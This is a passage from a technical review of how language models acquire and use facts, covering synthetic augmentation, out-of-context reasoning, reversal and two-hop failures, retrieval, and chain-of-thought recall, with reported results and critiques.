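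Letting the original model look up passages in the books raised its accuracy to 60.4%. Yang and colleagues note that EntiGraph achieved 80% of that gain. This comparison favors EntiGraph, because a small model makes limited use of the passages it finds. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the right document in its prompt.

GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, so the trained model didn't just acquire GPT-4's existing knowledge of the books. But GPT-4 had each book in its prompt when it wrote the passages, so it may have made many of the inferences that the smaller model then memorised.

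The researchers' own mathematical model of EntiGraph works this way. It treats the source text as a network of stated links between entities. At each step, the writer picks two entities at random. If a chain of links leads from one to the other, the writer adds a direct link between them, and also links the first entity to every entity along the chain. Training only memorises the links in the text. After $t$ steps, the share of all possible links that the model knows is approximately

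$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1 - a_k)^t\right).$$

Here $p$ is the share of possible links stated in the source, and $C$ is the share that the writer can eventually add. Some links are more likely to be added than others, and $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of links that each step has probability $a_k$ of adding. Accuracy rises quickly, then more slowly, and stops rising once the text contains everything that can be deduced. If the source states 3% of the possible links among 100 entities, the theoretical ceiling is around 90%. The formula fits the measured scores closely, but a sum of this kind can fit many smooth curves.

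The main risk is that the passages contain invented relations. The researchers checked some of them for a few books and found no errors, but they warn that errors could be more likely with harder material, such as research papers.

### Letting the model choose how to study

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the model chooses how to rewrite each document. It first proposes ways to study the document, such as a timeline for a historical period, and then applies each one separately. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B after training on different versions of the same documents. Each augmentation method produced about 4 billion words.

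| Training text | Obscure facts from Wikipedia | Information from company filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active reading, with the type of test described | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

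The researchers left out EntiGraph because it had done worse than generated questions in earlier tests, although they acknowledge that it generalised better.

Lin and colleagues checked whether active reading did best because its text included more of the answers. They searched the generated text for the answers to 100 of the Wikipedia questions. With enough text, every method covered most of them, and generated questions covered the most. Active reading produced more varied wording, which the researchers think explains its advantage, but they didn't isolate the effect of varied wording. Because most test answers were in the training text, the scores measure recall of stated facts and provide little evidence of whether the model can infer new ones.

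These scores also depended on the researchers training only on documents that contained the answers. When they added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the same questions fell substantially. The wrong answers were often plausible. For example, one model named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an award he had won in another year. Raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pre-training text restored the accuracy, but the researchers don't fully understand why.

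They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the larger test that the Wikipedia questions came from, up from 7.3% before this training. Llama's 405-billion-parameter model scored 17.1%. The method required a lot of training, with a final run of 8 trillion tokens, half of them ordinary text.

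*Deductive closure training* has a model deduce what follows from a new fact, then fine-tunes the model on those deductions. Yang and colleagues describe it as the most relevant earlier work on editing facts. Lampinen and colleagues similarly train on inferences made in context.

### Conclusions that no document states

Models sometimes draw conclusions from their training data that none of its documents state. *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines *out-of-context reasoning* as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the prompt or the output, such as when a model answers a two-hop question immediately.

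In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could act on a description that appeared only in its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. The test prompt named Pangolin and asked an ordinary question in English, and a correct response had to be in German.

Training on 300 different paraphrases of each chatbot's description gave 17% accuracy across the seven tasks. Training on 300 copies of one description gave at most 6%, which was not clearly better than the untrained model's 2%. Examples of other chatbots doing their tasks did not help unless the data also contained paraphrases. When the prompt identified a chatbot only by a detail such as the company that made it, the best model scored 9%. Even small models could learn to state what a chatbot does, so acting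 on the description was harder. Evans cautions that GPT-3 was much weaker than recent models at combining facts.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could reach a conclusion that depends on thousands of documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't identify a place from nearby cities. After about 5,000 statements per place, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, name its country and suggest a typical food. It did this without a chain of thought or any training on such questions.

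To control for guessing, the researchers measured how often the model gave the same name when they asked about one of the other unknown places. The model consistently gave the name more often for the correct place. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, the model essentially failed at this task, though they did not allow a chain of thought there either. Results were less reliable on other tasks. In one, the model had to work out mathematical functions from inputs and outputs, and it never learned some of them.

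By contrast, models scored at chance in Balesni and colleagues' test with two invented facts. The training loss probably explains much of the difference. If the model represents City 50337 as Paris, it can use what it already knows about Paris to predict thousands of distances, so this inference lowers the loss on every training statement. But combining two invented facts doesn't make either one easier to learn.

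*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests logical relations by training only the vectors for new tokens, on statements such as $a < b$ and $b < c$, and then asking about $a < c$. The models mostly did better than chance, but they didn't answer consistently across individual queries.

### Learning from other facts how to use a new one

Training on *other* facts can also teach a model what to do with a new one. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, demonstrated this with short Python functions that had invented names. Training had two stages:

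1. For 100 functions, the model saw both the code and worked examples of running it.
2. For 100 other functions, it saw only the code.

The test gave the name of a function from the second stage and an input, and asked for the output. The code $s$ and an output $y$ contribute to different losses,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} = -\log p(s \mid c), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{run}} = -\log p(y \mid c, x),$$

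where $c$ is the prompt that identifies the function and $x$ is the input. The test functions contribute only to the first loss, which doesn't reward the model for running them. Qwen3 14B still gave the right output 37% of the time after both stages. Either stage alone gave little or no success.

In this setup, one piece of code was about as useful as up to 100 worked examples of running the function. That comparison doesn't count the first stage of training, though a team could reuse the result of that stage for many later functions. Varying the prompts that introduced the code was essential, as paraphrasing had been for the chatbots. Models could also learn all the code first and the worked examples later, and reinforcement learning then worked better than ordinary fine-tuning. Even so, Cook and colleagues found that models ran functions more reliably when the code was in the prompt.

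Training on code can also correct a bias in the examples. The researchers taught GPT-4o new ciphers, either from the ciphers' code or from worked examples that favoured certain shifts, such as 13. The model trained on examples did worse as the shift varied, much as McCoy and colleagues had found with GPT-4. The model trained on code was more consistent, and a combination of the two did best.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, went further and removed all meaning from the first stage of training. Their models memorised pairs of invented names, such as "Gene Finley" and "Cody Ross", separated by a meaningless symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", which gave the symbol a meaning.

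In one test, Qwen2.5 1.5B memorised 100 pairs of invented books and authors. After fine-tuning on a question about one pair, it could answer about three-quarters of the author questions when they were worded in ways it had not seen. With 50 pairs in the fine-tuning data, its accuracy on new wordings rose with how well it had memorised the pairs, from 35% after three passes through them to 98% after 20. The models also answered in four other languages, although all the fine-tuning was in English.

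The scoring was lenient, because an answer counted if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. Across five relations, the model scored 36% on ordinary questions even before the second stage. But a stricter measure, the average probability of the right answer to the training question, also improved, rising from 0.18 to 0.79 for pairs left out of the second stage.

These results seem to conflict with the failure of Allen-Zhu and Li's models on fixed-order biographies. The difference is probably in the text before the answer. Those models could rely on a person's other details, but the rote pairs contained only the name and the symbol, so the model had to associate the answer with the name. When the researchers left out the symbol, the model memorised the pairs but could not generalise. Repetition therefore doesn't prevent transfer if the name is the main cue and the text marks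 the relation consistently.

Harder uses of the memorised facts improved less. After training on some pairs in reverse, the model correctly answered 26% of reverse questions about the other pairs, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues report that deeper memorisation raised two-hop accuracy from 14% to 36%. This is weak evidence, because accuracy stayed at 14% through 15 passes and rose only at 20, while accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions was the same at 15 and 20 passes. With the facts in the prompt, the model scored 100% on reversals and 95% on two-hop questions.

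### Why the same training can teach false conclusions

If a model extends patterns from some facts to others, it may also extend patterns that are only coincidences. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that one mechanism produces both the correct and the false conclusions.

If the training text says that Alice lives in Paris, Alice speaks French and Raul lives in Paris, a model can reasonably infer that Raul speaks French. But if the text says "Alice codes in Java" instead of "Alice speaks French", the model may infer that Raul codes in Java, even though living in Paris has nothing to do with Java.

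In a simplified one-layer model, a table of weights connects each person to each answer:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{Alice} \to \text{Paris}} & w_{\text{Raul} \to \text{Paris}} \\ w_{\text{Alice} \to \text{French}} & w_{\text{Raul} \to \text{French}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

The three training statements fix three of the table's entries and leave $x$ free. A transformer builds this table by multiplying two matrices. As in Ma and colleagues' work on reversal, gradient descent then favours a small nuclear norm, which is lower for $x = 1$ than for $x = 0$, so training also connects Raul to French. The same happens if "Java" replaces "French", because the norm doesn't depend on what the words mean. If the model instead learns the table as a single matrix, training favours a small sum of squares, which leaves $x$ at zero, so the model connects Raul to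 neither French nor Java.

The theory also predicts that a few examples are enough. Suppose that for each city, the text gives the language of $m_{\text{train}}$ residents and leaves out that of $m_{\text{test}}$ others. If training makes the right answer beat every wrong one by at least 1 for the stated facts, its lead for the unstated ones is at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}} / m_{\text{test}}},\; 1\right\}.$$

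If the text gives the language of 20% of the residents, the lead is at least $\sqrt{20/80} = 0.5$. The proof covers only the one-layer model with fixed attention.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on five full-sized models, using invented people and the same 20% split. The table shows the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 means it always came first. Five of the ten candidates were of the right type, so a model that guessed among those five would average 2.

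| Model | City and its real language | City and a mismatched language | Country and programming language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

Gemma learned the false associations almost as well as the true one. Mistral did no better than guessing on the mismatched languages, and Qwen did worse than guessing on both kinds of false association. The one-layer theory can't explain these differences because it treats true and false associations alike. Prior knowledge probably can, since the models already associated Paris with French before fine-tuning.

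Augmentation could make a coincidence in a small set of documents look like a rule. If the only two Parisians in a company's records both code in Java, a thousand passages about them will repeat that pattern without adding a counterexample. Including Parisians who use other languages should weaken the pattern. Huang and colleagues leave prevention to future work.

### Keeping test answers out of the training text

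A team that only wants a model to answer questions about its documents can put every useful conclusion in the training text. If the team also wants to test whether the model can reach conclusions by itself, it has to leave some out. It should choose which ones to leave out before generating any text, and it should not show the test questions to the model that writes the text. One version of active reading describes the test to that model, which makes the model more likely to write out the answers.

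Training data can give away the answer to a test question even after exact copies of the question are removed. If a two-hop question asks for the city where an invented band played its first gig, any passage that mentions both the band and the city could reveal the answer. EntiGraph would generate such a passage whenever it grouped the band, the club and the city. The tester can search for passages that contain both names, including aliases and translations, then have another model check whether any remaining passage answers the question. Lin and colleagues used a check of this kind to measure coverage, and it would work equally well as a filter. Berglund and colleagues checked by hand that none of their paraphrases contained an example of a chatbot doing its task.

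The filtered text is most informative in a comparison of three models, each trained on the same number of tokens:

| Training text | What its score measures |
|---|---|
| Original documents only | Guessing, and any transfer without augmentation |
| Augmented text without the test conclusions | Transfer to conclusions the text doesn't state |
| All the augmented text | Recall of stated conclusions, as well as transfer |

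If only the third model does well, augmentation has supplied the answers without improving the model's ability to infer them. The second training set can still state the same kind of conclusion about other bands, since Cook and colleagues found that models need such examples. The tester should also include a few coincidences, such as giving several bands from one city the same favourite colour, and check whether the model extends them to a new band from that city.

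## Supplying facts and reasoning at answer time

Augmentation requires someone to predict, before training, which conclusions a model will need. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and add text when a question arrives. In *retrieval*, a search system finds a relevant document and puts it in the prompt. In a chain of thought, the model writes out what it can recall.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) compared training facts into a model's weights with putting them in its prompt, using 30 facts from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately altered facts. After 20 training passes, Qwen3 4B recalled all 30 in the wording it was trained on but only half in other wordings. With the facts in its prompt instead, it got 83% right.

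### Why a fact works in the prompt

Suppose a user tells a model that Plato taught Aristotle and then asks who taught Aristotle. As in the earlier test with fictitious celebrities, the model can find "Aristotle" in the user's statement and copy the other name, so it doesn't need a stored link from Aristotle to Plato.

Training on the sentence rewards the model only for predicting the words in it. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat this as one case of a wider problem, which they name after experiments with rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze. When researchers put them back hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right places, so they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly fail to do this.

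Let $x$ be an input such as a document, $t$ a task such as a question about it, and $f(x,t)$ the right answer. The model trains on sequences of the form

$$[x,\; t,\; f(x,t)].$$

Now take another task $t'$ that applies to the same document, and suppose the model has learned to do $t'$ with other documents. The claim is that training on $x$ with $t$ will not generally teach the model to produce $f(x,t')$ once $x$ is gone from the prompt. For the Plato sentence, this predicts one failure in four cases:

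| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? (trained) | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? (untrained) | Correct | Wrong |

Lampinen and colleagues allow for exceptions where word associations are enough to suggest the answer.

### Retrieval that always finds the right document

The researchers trained transformers from scratch on tasks that separate these cases. In one task, the model learned 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 input symbols into output symbols. Some pairs of symbols appeared in a codebook's definition but never in an encoding exercise. The model could recite these definitions and could use the pairs when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, its accuracy on those pairs was close to zero.

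Another task had 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data included the reverse of all but 200 of them, and the model still failed on those 200.

Lampinen and colleagues then added an *oracle*, which always placed at least one relevant document in the context, usually among irrelevant ones. They used the oracle in both training and testing, but computed no training loss on the retrieved text. With the oracle, the model did very well on both tasks. Neither larger training batches nor irrelevant documents produced this improvement, so the content of the documents mattered.

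The oracle helped less with navigation. Agents learned to reach 15 objects in each maze and then had to find five others they had only passed. Their success rate improved with retrieval but stayed far from perfect. In one version, the researchers had to restrict the retrieved records to routes that began at or near the agent's starting point.

The oracle succeeds on reversals and codebooks by turning the one hard case into one that the model had already passed, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this partly restates the known value of retrieval. Their result on the effect of practice is more informative. One in eight of the reversal training examples contained a fact and its reverse together, which gave the model practice in working out the second from the first. When the researchers removed these examples, accuracy on the held-back reversals was only about 12%, even though the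 oracle still supplied the right document. A similar change to the codebook data left accuracy at about 6%.

### When all the facts are in the prompt

Ordinary pre-training may not provide enough of this practice. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested base models (those without fine-tuning) pre-trained on at least a trillion tokens. The prompt contained three people's birth years and statements that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group.

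Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, and every other model was within five points of guessing. If a model solves a share $s$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, a score of 50% means

$$s + \frac{1-s}{3} = 0.5, \qquad s = 0.25.$$

The 8-billion-parameter models solved about a quarter of the questions, even though the prompt was only seven sentences long. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text removed most of their advantage. With or without the extra text, the models almost always correctly repeated a birth year stated in the prompt, so they could find single facts but not reliably link them. They had to answer immediately and had much less training than commercial models, so this result describes what pre-training alone had taught models of this size.

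*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar failure arises. Llama 2 7B could follow an invented chain such as "A is the father of B, B is the father of C" when the prompt contained nothing else. Adding one unrelated chain halved the probability of the right answer, because the model chose almost at random between the ends of the two chains.

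A three-layer transformer that they trained on symbolic chains guessed in the same way at first, then abruptly learned to answer correctly. By the end of training, it used one layer for each step:

1. In the first layer, the second entity in each fact copies the first, so B carries a record of A, and C carries a record of B.
2. In the second layer, the question about A finds the entity that carries a record of A, which is B.
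3. In the third layer, the question uses B to find C.

The model never has to look up the second fact in its weights, the step that failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with stored facts.

Fine-tuning Llama on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain, corrected the problem, and the improvement extended to prompts with five chains in total. Allen-Zhu is more pessimistic about adding such skills after pre-training and recommends including examples of in-context reasoning early on. This view is compatible with the Llama result if Llama already had most of the necessary mechanisms, or if it learned something specific to this kind of prompt.

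A model that can use its context may still answer from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested models on prompts that contradicted facts they had memorised. Rewording the question or adding unrelated prose substantially changed how often the models followed the prompt. Post-training had no consistent effect across model families. A document that corrects an outdated fact may therefore fail to change the answer.

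### Finding the document

An oracle retriever is given the relevant document, while a real search system has to find it using only the question. Reverse questions are fairly easy because the sentence about Oasis's first gig contains both "Oasis" and "Boardwalk", so a search for either name can find it. Two-hop questions are harder. The document that places the Boardwalk in Manchester may not mention Oasis, so a search based on the question's words could easily miss it.

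One solution is to search again as the model reasons. Once it has written "Boardwalk", the next search can use that name. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) describes IRCoT, which searches after every sentence of the chain of thought. On a multi-hop benchmark, IRCoT raised F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 15 points. But searching this often becomes impractical when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. Another method, FLARE, searches only when the model gives a token low probability. This takes fewer searches but would miss errors in tokens that the model gives high probability.

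### Why writing helps a model recall

A chain of thought can bring facts into the context without a search system. On two-hop questions, it also avoids the problem of finding the bridge entity too late in the layers. *Back Attention* (2025) examined such failures in Llama 2 7B. When information about the bridge entity reached the end of the question at layer 28, the model could combine it only with knowledge stored in layers 28–31, the last four of its 32 layers. If the model writes the bridge entity's name, that name goes back in at the first layer as a token, so the second lookup can use the whole network.

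Writing out reasoning also helps a model recall a single fact, though it is less obvious why. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 45.2% of trivia questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause in three models whose reasoning they could turn on or off. They collected 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions and measured *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Reasoning raised *pass@k* in every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that were very unlikely without it, as well as making likely answers more reliable. It did not help more on questions that needed several steps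 than on simple ones, though the sample of complex questions was small.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until the text matched the original's length. The table shows accuracy with one answer per question.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
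| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Reasoning that recalls facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Reasoning that recalls only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Repeating "Let me think." helped more than including it once, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, longer filler helped more up to about 2,000 tokens, after which the benefit declined.

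Related facts also help, an effect that Gekhman and colleagues call *factual priming*. They extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This worked better than filler of the same length. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. Given the extracted facts about earlier kings, it correctly answered Birendra, but with filler it named the seventh king.

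Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to these facts. But if the rows in the table are comparable, filler alone accounts for 5.6 of the 7.3 points gained on SimpleQA-Verified and 9.7 of the 11.2 on EntityQuestions. The facts may matter more for answers that appear only after many attempts. The filter kept facts that mentioned the right answer for some other reason, so some of the priming may have come from narrowing the list of candidates.

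### When the recalled facts are wrong

False facts in a model's own chain of thought can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each chain. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

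Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, so chains with false facts would end in wrong answers more often even if the false facts did no harm. The researchers therefore compared chains for the same question. The gap in accuracy remained but appears to have been considerably smaller. This is still a correlation, since something else may have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer.

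The table's last row shows the scores after keeping only the chains whose facts were all correct. The practical drawback of this method is that a system that can check facts on the web could often search for the answer instead.

### Training a model to reason from its own knowledge

Models can learn to make better use of this kind of reasoning. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash in three stages:

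1. **Learning the facts.** The model trained on documents about two separate sets of invented categories.
2. **Learning how to reason.** A stronger "teacher" model wrote chains of thought for a few questions about the first set. These recalled relevant facts, considered candidates and checked them. The teacher saw the right answers, and the researchers discarded any chain that ended with a wrong one.
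3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered 974 questions about the first set, and training rewarded correct answers.

The second set appeared only in the first stage, so it tested whether the reasoning would carry over to other knowledge. The researchers compared this method with fine-tuning and with augmentation, both followed by reinforcement learning without a chain of thought. They also compared it with giving the model all the documents in its prompt.

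The reasoning model did especially well on syllogisms, such as inferring that dogs are warm-blooded from two separate facts about dogs and mammals. On the first set, it did about as well as the model with the documents in its prompt. It did similarly well on the second set, where augmentation was no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Augmentation failed to carry over to the second set partly because the added text did not cover that set. It could still have helped, since varied biographies of some people made facts about others easier to recall in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The test of the reasoning model was also limited. Both sets had hierarchies of the same shape, so it remains unclear how well the training would transfer to differently organised knowledge.

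Strict reversals, in which no other chain of facts leads to the answer, were much harder. The reasoning model did better than augmentation on those in the second set but far worse than the model with the documents in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues tested reversals further with Berglund's fictitious celebrities. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low.

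The model succeeded by proposing names and checking them. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and rejected both. Each check runs forward from a name to a description, so the model never has to reverse a fact.

This works only if the model proposes the right name and checks every candidate accurately. Suppose it proposes the right name with probability $g$, after $n$ wrong ones. If it recognises the right name with probability $v$ and mistakenly accepts each wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, its chance of success is

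$$g\,v\,(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Even if $g$ and $v$ are both 1, a 2% error rate on each of 60 wrong names cuts the chance of success to about 30%. The test also had only 120 names, and the model had practised listing them. With real people, the model would need some other clue to narrow the search.

### Retrieve, reason or retrain

The best choice depends on whether the model has the fact, how often the fact changes and how many questions people will ask about it.

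| Situation | First method to try | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing or changes often | Retrieval | The search may fail, or the model may ignore the document |
| The model has the facts but fails to combine them | Chain of thought | One false fact can spoil the answer |
| The model has the fact but rarely produces it | Chain of thought, or reinforcement learning if there will be many questions | Neither helps much if the fact is missing |
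| The question reverses a known fact | Retrieval | It needs a document that states the fact |
| Many questions concern a stable set of documents | Training on varied text | Someone must anticipate how people will use the facts |

Reinforcement learning can sometimes make a chain of thought unnecessary. *Beyond Reasoning* rewarded three small models for correct immediate answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on facts that were not in the training questions. Prompting the original models to reason or taking the most common of 32 answers helped less. But these models had no special training in reasoning, so a chain of thought might help more in models with such training. Reinforcement learning also brought no real gain on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced the correct answers at all.

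Ma and Hewitt instead trained a model by rewarding correct answers it gave after a chain of thought. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on trivia questions like those in training, but only from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. Its reasoning became slightly longer without clearly getting better, and it often just reached the right answer sooner.

Neither kind of training is suited to adding new facts. A team that adds facts through fine-tuning has to fine-tune again whenever the facts change, and each update can damage what the model learned from earlier ones. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught a model several sets of facts in sequence. After five further updates, the model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set. Including samples of the earlier sets in each update raised this to 84.8%. However, when they ran their full method on six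 sets, the model learned much less from the last set than from the first. Ordinary fine-tuning may not have this limit, because their method allows each weight to change only within a narrow range.

Briefly training a model at answer time does not combine the advantages of training and retrieval. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* tested this on documents too long for the model to attend to in full. Training the model on the whole document just before it answered recovered none of the accuracy lost by truncating the text.

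Before building a search system, a team can simulate perfect search by putting the right document in the prompt by hand. If the model still answers wrongly, better search won't fix the problem. The team can then remove unrelated text, state the bridge fact explicitly or allow a chain of thought, one change at a time, to find out what keeps the model from using the document.
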